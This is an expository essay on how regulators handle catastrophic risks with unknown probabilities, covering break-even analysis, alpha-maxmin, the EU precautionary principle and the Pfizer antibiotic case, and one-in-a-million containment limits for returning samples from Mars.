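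The missing health value may not matter much here. EPA's annual figures add up to a fall of about 765 tons in emissions of nitrogen oxides (which help form both pollutants) through 2032, or a rise of about 220 tons, depending on how many of the new turbines operators build. The omission would matter far more in a rule meant mainly to protect health, though even then it wouldn't necessarily defeat the rule. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that Congress largely told EPA to set air standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of better health.

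A separate White House policy limits the costs of new rules without counting their benefits, even those an agency can measure. *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) required agencies to keep weighing costs against benefits, but also to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each significant new one that imposes costs. In fiscal year 2025, the costs of an agency's new rules minus the savings from repeals had to be "significantly less than zero". From 2026, each agency has an annual cost allowance. Unless an exception applies, such as the one for rules that the law requires, a rule that prevented a trillion-dollar loss would use as much of the allowance as an equally expensive rule that achieved nothing.

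### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis, which OMB recommended in 2003 for benefits that agencies can't quantify, keeps analysts from implicitly treating an unknown probability as zero. The analyst calculates how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost, then judges whether it is plausibly that large. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for antiterrorism rules, where it could estimate the cost of the security measures but not the probability of an attack.

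Suppose that a rule costs $500 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The break-even point is

$500 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0005

so the rule pays for itself if it reduces the annual probability of disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. Cutting the probability from 0.15 to 0.10 percent would be enough. If the rule would eliminate only a tenth of the danger, the probability would have to start at 0.5 percent a year or more. The agency therefore needs some idea of how well the rule would work as well as how likely the disaster is.

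Judging whether a probability is above the break-even point is often easier than estimating the probability itself. Disagreement among experts matters only if their estimates fall on both sides of that point. In that case, break-even analysis only identifies the question they need to debate, which is whether the probability is above or below it.

The result also depends on who chooses the disaster. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. With that loss, the same $500 million rule would need to reduce the annual probability by only about one in 1.2 million. With an accident that costs $10 billion, it would need to reduce the annual probability by 5 percentage points. An agency that wanted the rule could pick extinction, and a critic could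 pick the smaller accident. The agency's analysts choose first and OMB's reviewers can object, but the calculation provides no basis for preferring one disaster to another.

### Farber's weighted rule

Farber's preferred tool, alpha-maxmin, is a softened version of maximin. The decision-maker takes a weighted average of the worst and best results that the rival models predict, giving the worst a weight of alpha (α) and the best a weight of 1 − α. An alpha of 1 is the same as maximin, and an alpha of 0 counts only the best result.

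In Farber's example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion from some decision, the other predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely either model is to be right. The weighted harm, in billions of dollars, is

α × 10 + (1 − α) × 1 = 1 + 9α

With an alpha of 0.3 this comes to $3.7 billion, and with an alpha of 0.8 it comes to $8.2 billion. If a rule costing $5 billion would prevent the harm completely, the more optimistic official would reject the rule and the more pessimistic one would adopt it. The answer changes at an alpha of about 0.44. (Farber would first adjust each model's figure for how risk-averse the official is, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

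In this example, alpha works exactly like a probability that the worse model is true. In general, though, alpha is the weight given to the worst case for the option being considered, and that case can differ between options. In Ellsberg's unknown urn, the worst case for a bet on either red or black is that the urn contains no balls of that colour. An alpha of 0.6 therefore makes a $100 bet on either colour worth 0.6 × $0 + 0.4 × $100 = $40, while the same bet on the known urn is worth $50. The player prefers the known urn for both colours, which no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn could explain.

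Farber likes the rule because it needs only simple arithmetic and lets outsiders see the value judgement. An elected or appointed official would pick the weight, and so would have to say how pessimistic to be. That is a reasonable arrangement, because legislators and journalists could question the choice.

Choosing the worst case is harder, and it can matter much more. Suppose a third model puts the expected harm at $100 billion. Even an official with an alpha of only 0.05 would now get a weighted harm of $5.95 billion and adopt the $5 billion rule. Fifty other models predicting $1 billion would not change the result, because the method uses only the two extremes. Farber would limit the choice to cases "plausible enough to be worth considering", but someone must then decide how plausible that is without agreed probabilities. A variant also gives some weight to the middle of the range, where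 the evidence is usually better, but analysts need to know more about the probabilities there to use it.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (Legal Planet, 2022) proposes replacement text for the Circular that starts from the old environmental rule on low-probability catastrophes. Farber's text would require agencies, at a minimum, to describe alternative scenarios, but it doesn't insist on any one method of analysing them. Agencies would consult OMB about the method, so the White House would have some say in it.

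### Looking for plans that rarely fail

Another approach is to look for a policy that does acceptably well in many possible futures, rather than for the best policy. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, developed a method for this called robust decision making, which Farber considers particularly promising. Analysts run a computer model of each candidate policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They find the conditions in which a policy does badly, redesign the policy to cope with them, and run the model again.

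A coastal agency might test a sea wall against 1,000 combinations of sea-level rise, storm strength and population growth, and find that it fails in 120 of them. Nearly all of those failures involve both fast-melting ice and heavy building behind the wall. The agency can't do much about the ice, but it could restrict the building and test the plan again. It doesn't have to estimate how likely fast melting is at any stage.

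The share of failures depends on which combinations the analysts chose, so 120 failures do not mean a 12 percent chance of failure. If the analysts had included more futures with fast-melting ice, the share would have been higher. They also effectively pick the worst case when they set the range for each input. There is no alpha, but somebody has to decide what counts as failure and how much to pay to avoid it in a few more of the simulated futures.

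The method also depends on a model that is roughly right about how the harm would happen. Engineers know a good deal about how floodwater gets over a wall, but if nobody has thought of a disaster's mechanism, that disaster would not appear in any of the simulated futures, even if the model were run 100,000 times.

### Sunstein's catastrophe principle

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran OMB's regulatory office under President Obama, is a leading critic of the precautionary principle but has defended a version of it for catastrophes, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Farber describes several forms of this version, each stricter than the one before.

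The mildest form requires only that regulators consider catastrophes, even very unlikely ones. Suppose the $500 million rule would probably reduce the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.04 percentage points, an expected benefit of $400 million. The agency would have to include that $400 million in its analysis, but could still reject the rule because it costs more. A stricter form adds a margin of safety, on the grounds that people sensibly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. An agency willing to pay a 25 percent premium would adopt the rule. In the most aggressive form, which Sunstein thought only sometimes appropriate, the regulator identifies the worst-case scenario and tries to eliminate it. Sunstein later endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with limits to keep it sensible.

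The insurance version is attractive, but it works best when the probability is roughly known, as it is for house fires. Without an expected loss, a regulator can't calculate a premium 25 percent above it. The economist William Nordhaus, who also recommends paying a premium against climate catastrophes, admits that its size is hard to work out. The strictest version avoids this problem, but the regulator has to choose which scenario to eliminate, and eliminating it might cost an enormous amount.

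### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to take catastrophes much more seriously, but rejects both the precautionary principle and the idea of deep uncertainty. The argument against deep uncertainty is the Bayesian one that every decision, even a decision to do nothing, implies something about the probabilities. In a break-even analysis, for example, an agency that accepts the $1 trillion figure but rejects the $500 million rule as too costly is acting as though the rule would reduce the annual risk by less than 0.05 percentage points.

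When an agency claims to have no view on a probability, it is useful to point out that its decision implies one. The agency may still have no evidence for that figure. Two agencies could make opposite decisions, and each decision would imply a probability that supports it.

The objections to precaution are stronger. Research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might start it, so an instruction to avoid catastrophe doesn't settle whether to allow the research. Maximin also gives no guidance on preparing for a pandemic, because the worst outcome remains possible whatever the government does. Farber's rule avoids this second problem when it compares expected harms, since a vaccine programme that makes a pandemic less likely lowers the expected harm under both models, even though neither rules a pandemic out. A further objection, from Phillips-Robins, is that regulators who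 respond only to threats above some level of plausibility need numbers to set that level, and might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis.

The paper's example of a new heart drug is less convincing. The drug would probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. Maximin would reject the drug, which seems absurd largely because the experts have given a very small probability. The dispute is over what to do when experts can't give a probability.

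Phillips-Robins also accepts that standard calculations can fail for extreme risks. One reason is that some risks have fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme events are much more likely than on a bell curve. Climate scientists have estimated a 90 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by between two and five degrees Celsius, which leaves about a 5 percent chance of more. Warming beyond six degrees would be very unlikely on a bell curve, but with a fat tail the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent. Evidence for the middle of the range does little to show which distribution is right.

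The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, a fat enough tail in the probability distribution makes the expected loss infinite, which would justify spending almost everything on prevention. Analysts can avoid this by capping the loss at the value of human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on the value they choose.

Very small probabilities of very large losses cause similar trouble even without a fat tail. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone could justify a ban, and so could almost any other extinction scenario. Phillips-Robins answers in part that the more extreme the claimed effect, the less weight a single unreliable estimate deserves compared with what people already know about similar policies.

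Phillips-Robins proposed an amendment to Circular A-4 under which agencies would still start with numbers. When the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they would also have to make a plausible case for the policy in words. This would probably stop the weakest cases, though OMB's reviewers would have to judge which ones are plausible. Phillips-Robins also proposed telling agencies not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold, as some agencies do.

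## European risk classes and the precautionary principle in court

In 1998 the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a group of scientists that advises the federal government, sorted global environmental risks into classes in *World in Transition* and matched each class with ways of managing it. Under this scheme, an unknown probability helps determine which strategy applies. Klinke and Renn (1999), two of its main designers, described the scheme in English in *Prometheus Unbound*. It uses eight criteria. Two are the familiar ones, the extent of the damage and its probability. A third, "incertitude", covers how much assessors don't know about the first two. The others are how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether anyone can reverse it, how long it takes to appear, and how much public conflict it provokes.

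Eight criteria could produce a huge number of combinations. The council kept six, each defined by an extreme score on one or more criteria, and named them after figures in Greek myth.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Examples | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Nuclear plants, dams, large chemical works | Reduce the possible damage |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Earthquakes, AIDS, nuclear early-warning systems | Find out the probability |
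| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Some genetic engineering, mad cow disease | Apply strict precaution |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain, but lasting | Persistent organic pollutants, hormone-disrupting chemicals | Develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | High | High, after a long delay | Gradual climate change | Make people take it seriously |
| Medusa | Low | Low, but widely feared | Electromagnetic fields | Build public confidence |

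### Three ways of lacking a probability

Assessors of a Cyclops risk can estimate the maximum damage but not the probability, either because records are too short or because human behaviour keeps changing it. The class is named after the one-eyed giant because assessors can see only one side of the risk. The council's first recommendation was more research and international monitoring. Meanwhile, it said, governments should make those who create the risk pay for any damage and, in some cases, require them to insure against it.

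An attack on a nuclear fuel store would fit this class, even though the scheme puts nuclear power itself under Damocles, where the probability is supposed to be known. But the recommended research suits such an attack poorly. Longer records should improve estimates of how often earthquakes strike, but they are much less useful for predicting what attackers will do next. Wynne raised this problem with treating every uncertainty as a gap that more science will fill.

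The Pythia class is named after the oracle at Delphi, whose warnings were always ambiguous. It covers risks for which assessors suspect serious harm but can state neither its extent nor its probability. Klinke and Renn include the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet and the release of some genetically modified plants. For these risks, precaution comes before research. Regulators should limit where and for how long people use the technology, and keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

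Pandora risks are just as uncertain, but the damage would also be widespread, persistent and irreversible. A laboratory can measure how long a chemical lasts before anybody knows what harm it does, so persistence can serve as a proxy threshold, a limit on something measurable that stands in for the unknown probability. The council recommended confining long-lived substances of unknown danger to areas small enough to oversee. Regulators following that advice might have caught the ozone-destroying chemicals, which they would have missed under the US environmental rule of 1986.

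However, the council also divided risks into normal, intermediate and prohibited ranges, and persistence could put a substance in the intermediate range only if there was a well-founded suspicion that it caused harm. Nobody had that suspicion about the ozone-destroying chemicals when they came into use. An unknown probability did not automatically lead to a ban either. The council reserved bans for risks with extreme expected damage and little benefit, and even then society could agree to accept the danger.

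### What became of the classes

The council applied the scheme to 21 global risks and sent the results to the ministries for the environment and for research. In April 2000 Germany's federal government told parliament that it welcomed the new approach and thought it could help set priorities (Bundesregierung, 2000). It agreed that stricter international liability could be useful, and promised to examine the other recommendations one by one and take up the suitable ones.

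The six classes remained advisory, so a technology's place among them had no automatic legal effect. Their influence was mostly indirect. Ortwin Renn later wrote much of the 2005 framework of the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based foundation. That framework dropped the mythological classes and sorted risks as simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous.

Part of the difficulty was probably deciding who should classify a risk. Klinke and Renn thought that experts could do it "almost automatically" when nobody disputed the data. If a dispute over the data continued, a political body would have to decide. But such disputes are common for the risks that belong under Pythia and Pandora.

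### The Commission's conditions for precaution

The European Union instead applied one principle, precaution, to all such cases and set conditions on its use. The EU's founding treaty mentioned the precautionary principle only once, in connection with the environment, and did not define it. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, explained in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) how it intended to apply the principle to human, animal and plant health as well.

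The precautionary principle applies only after someone has identified a possible harmful effect and scientists have evaluated it as completely as they can but still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. The evaluation should give reasonable grounds for concern that the danger exceeds what the EU's chosen level of protection allows. A minority of scientists can supply those grounds if they are credible and reputable.

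The Commission stated that a lack of quantified probability, or of proof of cause and effect, should not justify inaction. It drew support from a World Trade Organization dispute over growth hormones in beef. The first panel had ruled that a risk assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk, but the Appellate Body overturned that interpretation.

Once these conditions are met, the choice of response is political. A government may ban the product, warn the public, pay for research or do nothing. If it acts, the measure must be proportionate and must not aim at zero risk, though the Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, giving health more weight than economic considerations. They must also treat the uncertain case much like comparable cases with complete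 data, so they should not regulate a poorly understood chemical far more harshly than a comparable well-understood one.

Finally, the measure is provisional, and officials must review it as evidence comes in. It has no set end date and stays in force for as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk still seems too high. This reverses the default in the US cost-benefit guidance, which tells agencies to consider more research before they regulate. Under the Commission's approach, officials can impose the restriction while research continues.

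A temporary ban can become permanent if nobody does the research. The Commission said that budget constraints and political priorities should not excuse long delays. It also allowed regulators to make the producer supply the evidence. According to the EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for products such as medicines and pesticides that need approval before sale. For other products, regulators can shift that burden to the manufacturer, but only case by case.

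### An antibiotic in pig feed

The first big court test concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into feed in very low doses to make animals grow faster. Doctors use some antibiotics in the same family, the streptogramins, to treat dangerous infections. The worry was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people.

Denmark had banned virginiamycin in feed based on a report from its veterinary laboratory. The laboratory conceded that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that they might need to. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN) for an opinion. According to Segnana (2002) in *The Precautionary Principle*, the committee replied in July 1998 that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the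 Danish data did not justify a ban. It said that a full risk assessment required quantitative evidence of resistance passing from livestock to people.

A week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats, which offered new evidence of such transfer. The committee answered that the experiment added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, where the member states' ministers meet, went against its advisers and banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. The Council called the ban an interim precaution that it could reconsider after further investigation.

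Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued and asked for the ban to be suspended while the case was pending. The president of the Court of First Instance refused in June 1999, for the reason given in the title of the court's *Economic interests cannot outweigh the need to protect public health* (1999). Pfizer lost the main case, *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council*, in September 2002.

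The judges held that regulators could not base a ban on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture that nobody had verified scientifically. But regulators did not have to prove that the harm was real or how serious it would be, because waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution. The Council could act on a risk that had solid scientific support but no proof, after as thorough an assessment as the circumstances allowed.

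Virginiamycin fell in the middle because researchers had evidence that resistance could develop in animals and pass to humans, but no measure of how often this happened. The court cited three studies on which the institutions had relied. SCAN had treated the missing measure as a reason not to ban the additive, while the Council thought the evidence of transfer was enough. The court also noted that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible.

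This test is close to the one the White House set for US environmental reviews in 1986 and, like that test, would miss dangers whose mechanisms have not been discovered. But if a danger passed the test, a US agency had to write about it, while the EU could take the product off the market.

The court said that a risk assessment must include "the degree of probability" of harm, and the EU's later AI Act also defines risk by probability and severity. Yet the court upheld a ban for which nobody had quantified the probability. It seems to have accepted a rough judgement that the danger was more likely than society should tolerate, without requiring a figure for either the probability or the tolerable level.

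### Overruling the scientists

Pfizer argued that the institutions had put politics ahead of science. The court replied that decisions belong to elected or politically accountable bodies and that scientific committees only advise them, since SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic responsibility. It also required an institution that rejects its committee's opinion to give reasons of at least the same scientific standard as the opinion. The Council met this standard largely by drawing a different conclusion from the committee's own analysis of the evidence.

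That division of work seems sensible, since SCAN had no special authority to say how much resistance was too much. But the court was lenient about the procedure. It found that SCAN's brief dismissal of the rat experiment was not a scientific opinion, and that the committee of national officials who had discussed the experiment was not an independent scientific body. It excused the missing opinion as exceptional because the institutions already knew enough to interpret the result.

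In a companion case brought by the manufacturer Alpharma, the court also upheld a ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, which the institutions had imposed without consulting SCAN about it. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the institutions could rely on what they knew about similar antibiotics and exclude any that doctors also used.

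The judges intervened only against a "manifest error", so a regulator with a few relevant studies had a good chance of winning. The ruling is evidence that the EU may act without estimating a probability, but weaker evidence that courts will stop it from acting on a weak suspicion. The interim ban became permanent, and from 2006 the EU prohibited all antibiotics as growth promoters, including those the Council had still allowed in 1998.

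### How EFSA reports what it can't quantify

SCAN had combined two statements, that there was no immediate risk and that it could not fully assess the risk. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which took over the work of such committees, now has rules for separating them. Under its 2018 *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, panels should list the uncertainties that affect their conclusion and express their combined effect as a probability, or a range of probabilities, as far as they can. They may base these probabilities on expert judgement. The guidance also defines verbal terms on a standard scale, where "likely" means 66 to 90 percent and "extremely unlikely" means 1 to 5 percent.

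To this extent EFSA has sided with the Bayesians, but its guidance keeps a category for uncertainties that experts feel unable to include in the figure. Experts must describe these unquantified uncertainties separately and avoid words such as "unlikely" or "negligible", which imply a probability. Years before EFSA wrote this rule, the NRC had done what it forbids by calling terrorist attacks both unquantifiable and remote.

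When experts leave factors out of a risk estimate, the probability they publish is conditional on what they assumed about those factors. Suppose a panel is 95 percent certain that a modified crop will not harm a butterfly if farmers follow instructions to plant it away from the butterfly's habitat. If the panel can't say how often farmers will ignore those instructions, the 95 percent figure doesn't cover the fields where they do, and an official who reads only the figure will be overconfident.

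EFSA's opinions on renewing the authorisations of genetically modified crops contain a milder version of this. Its panel typically concludes that, assuming the inserted DNA is identical to the sequence it originally assessed, it has found no new hazards, changes in exposure or scientific uncertainties that would alter its earlier conclusion. It attaches no probability to that assumption. Stating the assumption is useful because the Commission then knows what to check, but the panel has found only that nothing has changed, so any gap in the original assessment remains.

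Many newer plants may get no such assessment. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on rules that treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones if their genetic changes could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. These plants leave the category by meeting a legal test of equivalence, which doesn't require resolving the uncertainties about each one.

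### Counting the false alarms

Regulators who act before they have proof will sometimes restrict things that turn out to be harmless. Critics of precaution have published many supposed examples, which Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They found 88 cases in the literature that somebody had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if the authorities had regulated the supposed danger and later evidence showed that it did not exist.

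Four cases passed:

- the mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States in 1976;
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin;
- restrictions on irradiated food, as far as consumers' health was concerned;
- measures against an expected return of southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that had damaged the US maize crop.

Most of the others were real risks, dangers that scientists were still arguing about, or alarms that had never led to regulation. In some cases, reducing one risk increased another.

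The review seriously weakens the critics' list, since the critics had presumably chosen examples that helped their case. It doesn't show that only about 5 percent of precautionary rules are mistaken, because the 88 cases weren't a random sample of such rules, and a needless restriction that no critic wrote about could not appear among them. The unresolved cases may still prove to be false alarms. The definition also leaves out rules that are far too strict for a small but real danger, which may be a more common mistake than regulating a danger that doesn't exist.

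Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare compared with neglected warnings, and that the harm they do is mainly economic. The exception is the swine flu programme, in which the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can paralyse and occasionally kill.

### Does precaution forbid itself?

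The swine flu vaccine was a precaution that carried its own danger, which Sunstein considers normal for precautions. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. If the mere possibility of harm is enough to forbid an action, it also forbids both regulating and doing nothing, since either might do harm. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Klinke and Renn recall that the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a similar point, calling the drive towards zero risk the highest risk of all.

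Defenders of growth promoters used this argument. The Pig Site's *Healthy Pigs*, an article in the farming press, warned that banning medicated feed would cause thousands of extra *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* infections. It compared these with much smaller estimates of the danger from resistance. One study predicted that ending the use of virginiamycin in the United States would save less than one life in 15 years, and a 2004 draft by the US Food and Drug Administration put the risk at between 0.7 and 14 chances in 100 million.

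Those figures are less solid than they seem. The data did not allow a firm conclusion about whether farm use contributed to resistant infections in people, or by how much, so any estimate depended on an assumption about the question that had divided SCAN and the Council. The rise in food poisoning was also a forecast, and a 2003 World Health Organization review found that ending the use of growth promoters in Denmark had apparently not increased human *Salmonella* or *Campylobacter* infections. Vets did have to prescribe more antibiotics for young pigs with diarrhoea. Resistance among bacteria in farm animals fell sharply, which supported the ban but counted against the court's view that resistance is virtually irreversible.

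The usual reply to Sunstein is that hardly any government has adopted the version of the principle he attacks. The Rio Declaration says only that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, and the Commission tells officials to compare the consequences of acting and not acting, which include the side effects of a ban. This answers his charge that the principle leads to paralysis. But a principle that requires officials to weigh all the consequences starts to resemble the cost-benefit analysis it was meant to supplement, and officials must still weigh them without probabilities.

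The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more useful reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argues that regulators should require the same standard of evidence for harm from a precaution as for the danger it addresses. If a bare possibility of harm is enough to condemn an additive, it is also enough to condemn the ban, and Sunstein is right. Under a stricter test, such as the one in *Pfizer*, the evidence might be sufficient for only one of the two harms. Evidence that resistance could spread would count in favor of the ban, and the forecast of extra food poisoning would need comparable support to block it.

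Steel's rule can't settle a case in which both dangers pass the test. A regulator could then look for a smaller or more easily reversed restriction, as the Commission's demand for proportionality suggests. That was possible for virginiamycin, since the Council could have let farmers use it again if the fears had proved unfounded. It is much harder when a restriction might cause deaths, for example by delaying a vaccine, because lifting it later would not undo those deaths.

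## Returning samples from Mars

Nobody has found life on Mars, so any danger to the Earth from Martian microbes would probably count as "purely hypothetical" under the test in *Pfizer*. Space agencies nevertheless plan to handle the first rocks from Mars as though they carried a deadly pathogen. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid bringing in extraterrestrial matter that harms the Earth's environment, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary, but it doesn't specify the measures. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, suggests measures in its voluntary planetary protection policy.

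### Restricted and unrestricted return

COSPAR's current policy (2026) divides sample-return missions into two classes. A return is "unrestricted" if scientists agree that the body the sample comes from has no native life. Mercury, Venus, the Moon and some asteroids are in this class, and the policy sets no special precautions for the journey back. Every other return, including any from Mars, is "restricted". Containment is therefore the default, and the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks a body is lifeless.

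Comets, carbon-rich asteroids and icy worlds such as Europa can fall in either class, depending on six questions. COSPAR asks whether the evidence indicates that the body never had liquid water, that it never had usable energy, that it never had enough organic matter for life, that it later became hotter than 160°C, that it received enough radiation to sterilise it, and that equivalent material already reaches the Earth naturally, for example in meteorites. It calls for containment only if the answer to all six is "no" or "uncertain". An uncertain answer therefore counts towards containment, but a single "yes" is enough to avoid it, even if the other five answers are uncertain.

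For a restricted return, COSPAR's main demands are:

- The returning spacecraft must not suffer a destructive impact.
- Unsterilised samples, and any unsterilised hardware exposed to Martian material, must stay contained.
- Scientists must test the samples for life and biological hazards, or sterilise them, before distributing any part of them.
- If the container seems to have failed and nobody can sterilise the samples, the spacecraft must not return to the Earth or the Moon.

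COSPAR's policy sets numerical limits on the risk of contaminating other worlds, but none on the risk of contaminating the Earth. A mission to an icy world, for instance, should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying a living microbe into a region warm enough for it to multiply within 1,000 years.

### What the advisers said about the hazard

In 2009, a committee of the US National Research Council reported to NASA that the potential for large-scale harm from a Martian organism "appears to be low, but is not demonstrably zero". No organism found in extreme environments on Earth was known to make people ill, although some bacteria from deep-sea vents were evolutionarily related to human pathogens. The committee recommended treating samples from Mars as hazardous until proven otherwise. It described this as a deliberate choice to be cautious, not a reflection of what anyone expected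 to find.

The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), written for the European Space Agency (ESA), explains why the risk has no probability estimate. Nobody knows whether Mars has life, how likely a sample would be to contain it, or whether it could interact with life on Earth. The biologist Joshua Lederberg had called the last question "a conceptual impasse". A Martian microbe would not be adapted to infecting people, but human immune systems would not be equipped to fight it.

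The study group concluded that it could not estimate the probability of harm as a frequency, but that experts could still call the risk low to express their shared belief. Knight would have agreed with the first point, and the second treats probability as a degree of belief, as Bayesians do.

The group then looked for a suitable version of the precautionary principle. The strictest it considered prohibits an activity unless its proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk. Nobody could show that for samples from Mars, and the group rejected this version mainly because it would have cancelled the mission. That reason won't persuade anyone who doubts that the mission should fly. Another version keeps an activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm, but there were no observations from which to set that level. The group settled on requiring the best available technology,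 with a numerical limit in case that technology was not good enough.

A 2025 review reached similar conclusions. Stoll (2026), in *2025 ESF MSR study*, reports that the samples NASA and ESA planned to collect probably pose less risk than material from deeper underground, where life would have more shelter from radiation. The reviewers still saw no reason to relax the precautions. They also wanted to weaken the old reassurance about organisms from extreme environments, because such organisms could endanger people with weak immune systems.

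### One in a million of what?

The 2012 group recommended keeping the probability of releasing a single unsterilised particle into the Earth's environment below one in a million. This limit covered particles at least 0.01 micrometres across, a width several thousand times smaller than that of a human hair. ESA's current version of this limit applies to the first 100 years after launch from Mars.

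This is the probability that a particle escapes, not that it contains life or harms anyone. The particle size is also a proxy threshold, like the tested capabilities in AI companies' safety policies.

The figure has a weak basis. NASA's planetary protection officer, John Rummel, proposed it as a draft requirement in a 1999 letter. He wanted to start from a level that governments and the public already accepted, and that was strict enough to show early how containment would affect the mission's design and cost. Rummel also co-wrote the 2012 report that endorsed the figure. The level comes from a 1973 notice in the US Federal Register, which treated a risk that small as "essentially zero". Other regulators then copied it.

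The European Science Foundation admitted that a justification for the threshold was almost impossible to find. It also pointed out that regulators use the same number for different things, such as a person's lifetime risk of cancer or annual risk of death. A Martian organism might threaten far more than one person. The 2025 reviewers kept the threshold as "a practical convention".

### Putting a ceiling on an unknown

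Even an arbitrary limit on release can be useful. If harm requires a release, then

chance of harm = chance of release × chance of harm given release

Suppose that engineers keep the chance of release below one in a million. Nobody knows how likely a release would be to cause a disaster, but even if every release caused one, the chance of disaster would be below one in a million. If only one release in 100 did, the chance would be below one in 100 million.

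The study group called the limit a "reduction factor" and illustrated it with Ulysses, a plutonium-powered probe launched in 1990 to study the sun. Safety reviewers had calculated that the mission would add at most 1.5 in a million to anyone's lifetime risk of cancer, assuming that an accident released the fuel. The chance of such an accident was less than 1 in 100,000, so the added risk was below

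0.0000015 × 0.00001 = 0.000000000015

or 1.5 in 100 billion. The Ulysses reviewers had estimates for both factors, while the Mars calculation needs only the first.

This approach works without the missing probability because every accidental route to harm passes through a barrier that engineers can design and analyse. The NRC had no comparable barrier at Diablo Canyon because it could not use engineering to control the chance that somebody would decide to attack.

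The ceiling applies to each mission separately, so ten missions that each just met it would have a combined chance of release of about one in 100,000. It also limits the probability of harm but not the size of the loss. Using Posner's figure of $600 trillion for human extinction, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $600 million.

The calculation also leaves out particles below the size limit. Rummel's draft set that limit at 0.2 micrometres, roughly the size of the smallest free-living cells then thought possible. By 2012 microbiologists had found smaller cells, and the study group had decided to consider viruses too. The smallest virus measures about 0.017 micrometres, so a container could have met the 1999 standard and still let virus-sized particles through.

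### Can anyone demonstrate it?

Testing alone can't show that the chance of a release is below one in a million. As a rule of thumb, if a system works in all *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million successful trials of the whole return journey. Aviation regulators also set very low limits on failure rates, but they can check them against records from millions of hours of flight.

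Engineers must therefore combine estimates for the parts. Suppose a container has two seals, and each fails once in 1,000 trips. If the failures are independent, both seals fail once in a million trips. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that one event, such as a hard landing, breaks both, the chance of a double failure is about 100 times the limit. Adding a third seal hardly helps if the same landing would break it too.

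Checking the container in flight is difficult too. The European Science Foundation warned that sensors are often not reliable enough to confirm sterility to one in a million, and that a micrometeoroid could puncture the container on the way home. In 1997 a US committee wanted continuous monitoring of the seal. The 2009 committee thought this too prescriptive, because verification had been a "stumbling block" in mission studies, and suggested that the money might be better spent on extra seals. Extra seals may well make a leak less likely, but COSPAR's instruction to abandon a compromised sample is useless if nobody can tell that the container has leaked.

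The whole calculation could also be wrong. Suppose that engineers calculate a release probability of exactly one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that their model has a serious flaw, in which case the true probability is one in 1,000. The overall chance of release is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flawed model. Improving the seals within that model would barely change the total, while an independent check of the model might reduce it a good deal. The 1 percent is itself a guess, but anyone who claims to have met the standard is implicitly claiming that this figure is very small.

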